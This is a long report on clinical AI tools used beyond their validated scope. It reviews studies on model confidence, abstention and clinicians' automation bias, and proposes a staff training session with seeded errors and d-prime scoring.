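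Those 11 questions show that a missing detail doesn't always make a question unanswerable. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for treating every question with a missing detail as unanswerable. Suppose a guideline recommends treatment for patients who score 2 or more on a list of risk factors. If a patient has 3 points and one item is missing, the recommendation is the same whatever that item is. If she has 1 point, the missing item could determine whether treatment is recommended. A good tool would abstain only in the second case.

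Some models abstained far too often. When Qwen2.5 7B had to reason step by step and could abstain, it declined to answer 60% of the complete questions in one collection, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 27%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut the abstention rate to 17%. Someone who rewrites a tool's prompt could therefore change how often it abstains without meaning to.

### Moving a model to a different exam

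In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) ran a test that more closely resembles moving a tool between hospitals. They gave US licensing exam questions to two small models, PubMedBERT and BioBERT, that had been trained on Indian entrance-exam questions.

PubMedBERT's confidence did not reflect the change. It answered 54% of the questions in each exam with a confidence of at least 0.7, but its accuracy on those questions fell from 57% on one exam to 44% on the other.

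The paper concentrates on errors that were both confident (at least 0.8) and clinically serious. Their rate rose from about 6% to 21% for both models. Much of this increase may have occurred because the team identified serious questions by keywords such as "most likely" and "next step". US licensing questions usually ask for a patient's most likely diagnosis or the next step, so many more of them would count as serious. When errors of all kinds are included, the share of questions that PubMedBERT got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.7 rose only from 23% to 30%.

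MedBayes-Lite is software that makes such a model abstain when it is uncertain. It runs the model 15 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and averages the probabilities. It then rescales them to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, which is known as temperature scaling. Finally, it calculates confidence from how concentrated the probabilities are:

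confidence = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ p log p

K is the number of options and p is the probability of each. Confidence is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one option has a probability of 1. The software refers any question with confidence below a chosen threshold to a person.

On the US exam, this reduced PubMedBERT's rate of confident, serious errors from 21% to 0.2%, and BioBERT's to zero. But with a threshold of 0.7, PubMedBERT answered only 3% of the questions (about 25 of 973) instead of 54%, and barely half of those 25 answers were right. BioBERT answered about two questions.

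Temperature scaling alone brought PubMedBERT's rate down to 1.5%, and the model still answered 11% of the questions, with 58% correct. The full method was no better than the original model at ranking answers from most to least reliable. It mainly lowered confidence for all answers, which helps if a model is overconfident but doesn't show users which answers they can trust.

Hossain and colleagues also altered 300 questions to see whether the software's confidence would change. It fell by 0.05 when they added an irrelevant detail and by 0.015 when they removed key evidence. It did not fall when they changed a number, such as a vital sign. A misplaced decimal point in a dose or a laboratory result might therefore produce no warning.

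The gains from MedBayes-Lite appeared only on exam questions. On questions about research abstracts, the small models were already well calibrated and the software made little difference.

On those abstracts, the team also tested a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking each question several times and measuring confidence by how often its answers agreed. The model was right 53% of the time, but it often repeated the same wrong answer, so this measure had an ECE of 0.445. The model's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.167. A clinician who asks a question three times and gets the same answer therefore has only weak evidence that it is correct.

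### Training a model to state its confidence

*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, June 2026) showed that models can learn to state more realistic confidence when answering questions about medical images. The team used two small models, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B. Such models can handle unusable images badly. When the team showed MedGemma a completely black picture, it described a solid mass and diagnosed kidney cancer.

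For each training question, the team collected ten answers with the real image and ten with a black one. They did the same with a different set of wrong options. If the model was right in seven of ten attempts, its target confidence was 0.7. During training, the model received a penalty equal to the squared difference between its confidence and this target. A squared penalty favours accurate confidence. If p is the probability of being right and c is the stated confidence, the average penalty for a single answer is:

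p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

This is smallest when c equals p, so the model is penalized for both overstating and understating its confidence. It received a further penalty if its confidence did not drop to match its accuracy when the image was black.

Average ECE across three sets of multiple-choice questions fell from 0.416 to 0.155 for MedGemma and from 0.558 to 0.169 for Qwen. The table shows each set separately. The training questions came only from the first set.

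| Question set | MedGemma: ECE | MedGemma: AUROC | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.57 → 0.88 |
| New, harder | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| New, hardest | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

On the familiar questions, MedGemma's expected calibration error (ECE) became slightly worse, but its confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A buyer who compared the two versions only on ECE would have rejected the more useful one.

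On the hardest questions, both models became less confident overall, but their confidence was still no better than chance at identifying the wrong answers. Senoglu and colleagues calculated that if the models gave recommendations only when their confidence was at least 6 out of 10, MedGemma's wrong recommendations would fall from 76 to 25 per 100 cases, and Qwen's from 80 to 20. This is because the models would make fewer recommendations, and those that remained would probably be about as unreliable as before. Low confidence on most cases of a certain kind is a good reason not to use the tool for them, but it doesn't identify the few answers that are right.

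It is unclear how far these findings apply to hospital notes. The gains come from small models choosing from a list of options, whereas a discharge summary contains dozens of statements. One confidence figure for the whole summary would be little help in judging whether the dose in the third paragraph is correct. The newest model in the four studies is GPT-5, from 2025, and current models may be better at signalling uncertainty.

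### The cost of abstaining too often

Every abstention leaves work for a person. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 notes a week and 50 of them are beyond it. The hospital can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Warnings on the 50 notes | Warnings on the other 950 | Share of warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Low | 25 | 48 | 34% |

The high threshold catches nearly all of the problem notes, but staff have to handle 330 notes themselves, most of which the tool could have managed. After a few weeks, they may start dismissing warnings without reading them, including the justified ones, or switch the tool off. This is a prediction, since none of these studies observed staff using a tool that abstains. The low threshold is less tiresome but misses half of the problem notes, and staff may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the output is safe.

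The better choice depends on how much harm a missed note could do and whether anyone has time to deal with the extra warnings. A labelled sample of the hospital's own notes can also help staff choose, if it includes some known out-of-scope notes and staff count both kinds of warning. Counting only the errors the tool avoids would favour a tool that answers almost nothing, as PubMedBERT did on the US exam.

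Ordinary software can provide some warnings without relying on the model's confidence. It can check a patient's age or detect a scanned page, and block a tool that nobody has tested on children or scans. Such rules are inexpensive and predictable, but they work only for limits that somebody has identified in advance and that the software can check for.

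## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong output

When neither the model nor other software gives a warning, the clinician reading the output is the last check. To test this check, researchers give clinicians output that contains errors, usually ones the researchers inserted, and compare their decisions with those made with correct output or no output. They mainly look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

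The measured harm from wrong output depends on the comparison. Suppose clinicians are right in 70% of cases on their own, 85% with correct output and 60% with wrong output. Accuracy is 25 points lower with wrong output than with correct output, but only 10 points lower than when clinicians work alone. The other 15 points are the help they would have got from correct output. Several of the experiments below had no group working alone, so their figures combine this missed help with the harm.

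### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Automation bias in medicine predates language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

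| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to a needless biopsy.

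Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. But radiologists working alone would presumably have rated more than a fifth of the images correctly, so the wrong suggestions probably misled them too. The drop may also exaggerate the harm to patients, because some neighbouring ratings on the scale lead to the same care.

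People may defer to wrong advice regardless of who gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The label did not affect the clinicians' accuracy.

### A biased model and its explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation of an AI model's answer helps clinicians reject the answer when it is wrong. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, according to The Hospitalist's report on the trial, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary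 disease.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The team also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and these lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Because the trial measured how clinicians did without AI, the whole 11.3-point drop can count as harm.

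About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's answer. With the accurate model, the heatmaps brought the gain to 4.4 points. With the biased model, they marked irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of old age, not pneumonia. Clinicians who saw these marks still did not recover from the drop.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which heatmaps worked much better. Radiologists who saw a manipulated AI answer before giving their own followed it in 36.1% of cases, and heatmaps cut this to 17.8%. When radiologists answered first, heatmaps cut the rate of wrong revisions from 33.9% to 17.2%. Answering first therefore seems to have protected them very little.

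The most likely reason for the disagreement is that one group could use heatmaps more easily than the other. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can glance at the marked spot and see normal tissue. The Michigan participants, who were not radiologists, had to work out that a mark over the bones meant the model was responding to age.

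Heatmaps may also add little on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The second rise could be due to chance.

Language models usually give a written explanation with their output, and the explanation can also be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

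### Planted errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of the effect of wrong chatbot advice, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources, but didn't have to. Half got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

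Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

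These averages understate how much scores fell on the altered cases, because half of the second group's cases had no errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on the altered ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). The same calculation for the first choice of diagnosis also gives about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

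The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with no advice. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which evidently didn't fully protect them from flawed advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that covers this trial and the mammography experiment, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

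A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. All 72 physicians could consult the recommendations. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation, averaged across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

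The errors may have been easy for the traffic light to flag, since people had planted them and the three rating models were unlikely to make the same ones. With an out-of-scope input, all four models may lack the same knowledge. If they have all learned little about children, for example, the light could be green for a wrong dose.

### Wrong risk estimates in breast imaging

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents at Ankara University. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, each with an estimated risk of cancer, and two radiologists checked them. Each report also had a second version with a deliberately wrong estimate, 33 to 80 percentage points away from the first. Each resident saw one version of each report and recommended what to do next.

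Ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, made the right recommendation in 91% of cases with a sound estimate and 89% with a wrong one. Ten residents in their first three years dropped from 77% to 45%. For cancers that came with a falsely low risk estimate, their correct decisions dropped from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25, while the advanced residents showed no decline.

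The junior residents did have some doubts. On a scale from 1 to 5, their typical confidence in an estimate was 4 when it was sound and 3 when it was wrong. The advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1. So a clinician can feel uneasy about an output and still act on it, particularly if they lack the knowledge to say what is wrong.

The advanced residents did far better than the very experienced radiologists had done in the mammography experiment, but the residents had a different task. They read a written description of the findings, so a wrong estimate often contradicted something stated explicitly on the same page. The radiologists had to interpret an image, which makes it harder to be certain that a suggestion is wrong.

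### Errors the model made itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used errors the model made itself. The system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

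Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended strongly on how they judged the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
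| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians rejected nearly all of the wrong answers whose citations seemed not to support them, but accepted about two-thirds of those whose citations seemed sound. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The bottom row also contains only 48 decisions.

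Still, checking whether a source supported the answer was useful, since CORA was right on 93% of questions with a supporting citation and 66% of those without one. This check would be less useful with an out-of-scope patient. For example, a guideline for adults may support the dose in the answer even though that dose is wrong for a six-year-old.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another worked with AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Subspecialists who didn't know which cardiologist had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted assessments and 13.1% of the assisted ones.

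The cardiologists reported no fabrication by AMIE in 91.6% of cases and a probably significant one in 6.5%. In one case, AMIE described excessive muscle ridges in the heart's left ventricle that were absent from the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. But nobody planted errors or searched AMIE's output for fabrications that the cardiologists had missed, so the trial doesn't show what share of fabrications they caught.

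### Why some errors are easier to catch

**Experience** helped in both breast-imaging experiments, but much less in the one that used real images. It matters most when it is relevant to the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong output. Even a senior surgeon is a non-specialist when her patient has a rare metabolic disease.

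Clinicians need access to **the source** to check an output. The same review reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. The cardiologists in O'Sullivan's study had the reports and raw data from the heart tests, so they could look up a suspicious finding and challenge it. A doctor correcting an AI scribe's draft may have only her memory of the consultation to check it against.

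A **visible contradiction** makes checking quicker. If a draft says "left hip" and the operation note says "right hip", anyone who reads both can see that one is wrong. A wrong diagnosis in one of the Pakistani trial's cases may not contradict any single line. It may fit the whole case only slightly less well than the right diagnosis, so the physician has to work the case out again to notice.

The effect of time is harder to assess. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed bad advice, so having plenty of time did not prevent the error. A clinician with one minute would probably check less, and would skip first any check that requires opening another document.

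The experiments may also exaggerate how often clinicians adopt a model's output in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in a real-world trial. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, this comparison could easily miss a few copied errors, or copied text that resembled what the physicians would have written anyway.

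### Why omissions are harder to notice

Research on automation distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows the machine's wrong output, from errors of omission, in which the user misses something because the machine didn't flag it. Information missing from a model's output tends to cause errors of omission.

The clearest evidence comes from images. In July 2026, Adnan Taib and other University of Nottingham researchers published an experiment that tracked where readers looked on mammograms (described in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers assessed 60 mammograms with and without AI, and that the AI missed the cancer in 14 of them.

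AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity for those 14 cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it, a drop from ten cancers found to between five and six. With the AI's reassuring result on the screen, readers looked at these images less often and for less time.

This fits an older explanation, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people allocate attention. When the machine marks a spot, the reader looks there and may see that the mark is wrong, but an unmarked image gives the reader no reason to look anywhere in particular.

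A week later, another study in the same journal found that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Both results can be true, because an AI that flags most cancers can improve detection on average while making readers more likely to miss the ones it doesn't flag.

Written output has the same weakness. A doctor can look for fabrications in a 60-statement summary by checking each statement against the record. To look for omissions, she has to go through the record itself, which may run to hundreds of pages, and check whether the summary includes each important fact.

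The cardiology trial suggests that clinicians notice only some of what is missing from a model's output. The cardiologists who worked with AMIE said it had missed something in 7 of the 107 cases, but the subspecialists found missing content in 19 of the assessments these cardiologists then wrote. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a subspecialist knows of tests and treatments that a general cardiologist may not. Cardiologists found some gaps only because they went back to the chart. For example, AMIE had taken the difference between two measurements of heart function for a mistake, when the patient had received treatment between the scans.

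Even so, AMIE's help reduced omissions overall, perhaps because it reminded cardiologists of things they would have forgotten. The subspecialists found missing content in 40 of the 107 assessments that cardiologists wrote alone, more than twice as many as when they had AMIE's help.

### Random errors and clustered ones

Most of these experiments scatter errors across cases, whereas out-of-scope errors cluster in certain patients, such as children on an adult ward or people whose records are mostly scans. In the Ankara experiment, some residents saw a wrong estimate for each report and others saw a sound one, so errors were no more likely for one kind of patient than for another. This is good practice for measuring automation bias, but it removes a clue that staff could have in real use.

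Clustering could make errors easier to catch, because staff who know the pattern can check the notes most likely to contain them. In the earlier example, the tool makes errors on 4% of adults' notes and 20% of children's. If 50 of 1,000 notes are children's, a reviewer who checks those 50 will find about ten errors on average, compared with two or three in 50 notes chosen at random. A high error rate in one group also gives staff more chances to notice that something is wrong with the tool.

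Errors on unusual patients could also be harder to catch. A clinician who has seen good output for weeks has reason to trust the tool when an unusual patient arrives, much as the radiologists did after ten correct suggestions. She may also know less about that kind of patient, which would make her less able to catch errors where the tool is more likely to make them. If each doctor sees only one such patient a month, no doctor sees enough errors to recognise a pattern.

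Errors that follow a pattern can also look like medical knowledge. Pneumonia is common in old age, so a model that keeps diagnosing it in 85-year-olds will seem sensible to someone who doesn't know it is responding to age alone. The Michigan trial comes closest to testing clustered errors, and its clinicians did badly. But they saw only nine cases, some with the accurate model, which was too few to learn how the biased model went wrong.

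The planted errors were also far more common than errors should be in a tool that a hospital keeps using. They affected 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment and half the cases in the Pakistani trial. Frequent errors may make clinicians more alert, in which case the experiments understate how often clinicians would miss a rare error. A fairer test would give two groups of clinicians a few hundred outputs with the same small number of errors. The errors would be scattered at random for one group and confined to patients over 80 for the other.

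## Teaching staff to notice out-of-scope use

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had reported that it was raising too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The software, from the record-system company Epic, calculated a risk score and was not a language model, but the case shows that what staff notice in daily work can lead a hospital to act.

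*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the false alerts to the change in patients. The pandemic brought in many people who had a fever without a bacterial infection, so a fever was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than when Epic built the model. A co-author of the letter chaired the committee that switched the model off.

Wong and colleagues checked the nurses' complaint against alert counts from 24 hospitals. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, which would have raised the share to 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed the same. But alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The counts confirm that nurses had more alerts to deal with, but they don't show that the model had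 become less accurate, because the team did not check how many alerts were correct and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

The nurses were better placed to notice a problem than readers of generated notes are, because alerts interrupt people and a ward will notice if it gets twice as many. A wrong sentence in a draft note is easier to miss because it doesn't interrupt the reader. If the sepsis model had started giving too few alerts instead of too many, the nurses might have had nothing to report.

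### Three groups of causes and their signs in a note

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. For each cause, they list what frontline clinicians should flag to the hospital's AI committee. The table's last column gives an invented example of how each problem might appear in a note written by a language model.

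| Change | What clinicians should flag | Possible sign in a generated note |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: a new test or device | Changes in how the hospital collects data | A faintly positive result from a new, more sensitive heart test becomes "heart attack" |
| Technology: new record software or templates | Changes that the IT department may have missed, and models that behave differently after an update | The allergy section has been empty in every draft since the update |
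| Population: unfamiliar patients | Patients whom the service rarely sees | A newborn's normal pulse of 130 becomes "abnormally fast heart rate" |
| Setting: a new ward or clinic | Output that makes less sense there | A letter about an outpatient visit gives a discharge date |
| Population: a new disease or treatment | Models that start to over- or underestimate risk | An older drug with a similar name replaces a new one |
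| Behaviour: new routines or billing codes | Changes in practice, and models that depend on diagnostic codes | A blood test that every patient now gets becomes "tested for suspected clot" |
| Behaviour: new medical terms | Models that a new definition could affect | Asperger's syndrome and autism appear as two separate diagnoses |

Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes failures with ordinary causes that the staff involved would not have connected with AI. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements differently. Another model, for rheumatoid arthritis, had an AUROC of 0.91 with data from a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital for poorer patients. When doctors drew on the skin around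 a mole with a surgical marker, the specificity of a melanoma detector changed by up to 40%.

Recognizing that their own practice is unusual or has recently changed is probably the hardest thing to teach staff. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to consider this often, but a nurse who has used a new template for a month no longer thinks of it as new. It may be easier for staff to ask the question after events they already hear about, such as a software update, a merger with another clinic or a new treatment guideline. They would then read drafts more closely for a week or two after each one.

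A single odd sentence in the tool's output is more likely to be an ordinary error than a sign that the inputs differ from those the tool was validated on. An error is stronger evidence of such a difference when it recurs in one kind of patient or has recurred since a particular day.

### Before, during and after

Before using the tool, staff can check the patient, the note and the data type against the tool's stated limits. Nobody will open a model card for every patient, so the hospital needs to summarize the limits in a line or two beside the screen. For the imaginary discharge-summary tool described earlier, the summary might be "Adults on general wards. Typed English notes with standard headings. Does not read scans."

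Doctors can sometimes still use the tool when an input is out of scope. If the only problem is a scanned letter from a cardiologist, a doctor can use the draft summary and read the letter herself. If the patient is a child and nobody has tested the tool on children, the doctor should write the summary without it.

Before opening the draft, she can also jot down two or three facts that it must contain, such as a penicillin allergy or a new dose of anticoagulant. Omissions are hard to notice mainly because they aren't on the screen, and the list gives her something to look for, though nobody seems to have tested this habit. With an AI scribe, she should write the list straight after the consultation. In a brief on AI in healthcare, AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may remember less about their patients than those who write their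 own notes.

The input may contain a mistake. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who planted one false detail, such as a laboratory value, in each of 300 cases. Six language models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their outputs on average. Prompts designed to prevent this lowered the figure only to 44%, so correcting an odd value before pasting the note into a model is still worthwhile.

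When reading the draft, staff can first check numbers, negations, who said what, and details that would be typical of a different patient. Earlier experiments and complaints have revealed serious errors in these places, in text that read smoothly. Suppose a scribe drafts a note about an eight-year-old boy with a cough, whose grandmother answers the doctor's questions through an interpreter.

| In the draft | What to check | What the doctor finds |
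|---|---|---|
| "Weight 52 kg" | Number | The nurse's chart gives 25 kg |
| "No cough at night" | Negation | The interpreter never translated the question |
| "Has type 2 diabetes" | Who said what | The grandmother was talking about herself |
| "Advised to stop smoking" | Typical of another group | The patient is eight |

The last error is absurd enough for anyone to catch. The first is more dangerous, because doctors calculate many children's doses from their weight. The second may be impossible to catch if the doctor doesn't speak the family's language, so she would need to ask the question again.

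If the tool cites sources, staff should also check that each source covers this kind of patient. Chanda and colleagues found that the physicians in their study usually gave up their own correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

**After finding an error**, staff should correct it in the note where it began, since another model may later read that note. They should then report it and include the uncorrected draft, the type of patient and note, and the date. Finlayson and colleagues want reporting to be easy and the hospital to tell the person who reported the error what it did in response. Fear of blame may also discourage reports. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a survey of 109 staff at one Romanian centre in 2026, those who knew more about liability for AI errors were more confident about disclosing them (correlation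 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for role). The survey can't show whether teaching staff about liability would make them report more.

Someone should then check ten recent drafts for similar patients. If the tool makes errors on 4% of drafts, there is only about a 6% chance that two or more of the ten will contain errors. If it makes errors on 20% of drafts for this group, the chance is about 62%. Two faulty drafts out of ten are a good reason to stop using the tool for such patients until the hospital has tested it properly. Finding one or none is weaker evidence that the tool works for them, because a tool with a 20% error rate would still produce that result in more than a third of checks.

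### A training session with seeded errors

Staff need practice applying the checks at the speed of normal work. The proposed session below, for the imaginary discharge-summary tool, takes 90 minutes and uses 40 short drafts, each with about half a page of source notes.

The trainers first collect the drafts and remove anything that identifies a patient. Where possible, they should use errors the tool made on the hospital's own notes, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Two clinicians separately check every draft against its source and settle any disagreement before the session.

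| | Faulty drafts | Sound drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope inputs | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Inputs the tool is validated for | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Four of the ten faults are omissions and six are false statements. Among the faulty drafts from out-of-scope inputs, one leaves out a new anticoagulant that appears only in a scanned letter. Another leaves out kidney failure that a patient had in intensive care. A third, written from notes without headings, describes a planned scan as already done. Six drafts from out-of-scope inputs contain no faults, so that trainees don't learn to reject every draft about a child or an intensive-care patient without reading it.

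| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Trainees read the tool's limits and sort eight patients into those it is validated for and those it is not |
| 10–30 | They check six practice drafts, of which two contain false statements and two contain omissions; after each one, the trainer shows what they missed |
| 30–70 | They check the 40 test drafts, with one minute for each and no feedback |
| 70–90 | They get their scores and discuss the drafts that most people got wrong |

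For each test draft, a trainee records whether the input is out of scope and whether the draft needs correction. If she thinks it does, she underlines the faulty sentence or writes in what is missing. Flagging a faulty draft counts as a detection only if she identifies the real fault, because otherwise a lucky guess would score as well as a careful check.

*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) proposes a four-stage method called SEED, which trainers could use for the discussion. The teacher points out the disagreement between the learner and the AI (surface), asks what each conclusion was based on (explore), considers what information about the patient the AI may have lacked (evaluate), and has the learner justify a choice (decide). A trainer might ask, "What did you know about this patient that was not available to the tool?" Heslin has not tested the method, and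 it begins only after somebody has noticed a disagreement, so it would help more with a strange diagnosis than with a missing allergy, which is harder to notice.

Heslin also suggests asking the tool why its answer differs from the learner's. Trainers should do this cautiously, because model-written explanations that contain errors can still persuade physicians.

### Scoring detection and false alarms

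Suppose a trainee reviews 40 drafts, 10 faulty and 30 sound, and flags 8 of the faulty ones and 6 of the sound ones. Her detection rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 20%. The detection rate alone is misleading, because someone who flagged all 40 drafts would score 100%.

False alarms also waste time. Faulty drafts would be less common in real use than in this session, where one in four was faulty. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a doctor with the trainee's detection and false-alarm rates will catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 17% of her flags will be justified. At five minutes each, the false alarms will take nearly 16 hours, and she may start checking less carefully to save time.

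A trainee can raise her detection rate just by becoming more suspicious. Psychologists separate this from real skill with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The table shows two trainees who both improve from 6 detections to 8.

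| | Faulty drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trainees before training | 6 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 1.53 |
| First trainee afterwards | 8 of 10 | 6 of 30 | 1.68 |
| Second trainee afterwards | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 2.12 |

The first trainee mostly became more willing to flag drafts, while the second became better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. The first trainee's change may still be worthwhile if a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to resolve.

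Trainers should also score the out-of-scope drafts separately, because a trainee who has learned the tool's limits but stopped reading the drafts can still get a respectable overall score. For example, a trainee might flag all 12 out-of-scope drafts and nothing else, and correctly point out the real faults in them. He would detect 6 of the 10 faulty drafts (60%) and raise 6 false alarms (20%). But his false alarm rate on out-of-scope drafts would be 100%, and he would miss every fault in the other drafts.

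Ten faulty drafts are too few to judge one person. A score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 49% to 94%, so the hospital should not use the score to decide who may use the tool. Class averages are more useful for finding the faults that most people miss.

To find out whether the training session works, the hospital could randomly assign staff to take the 40-draft test before or after it and compare the two groups. A second test three months later, with new drafts and fewer errors, would show how much of any improvement lasts.

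### General teaching and training on a particular product

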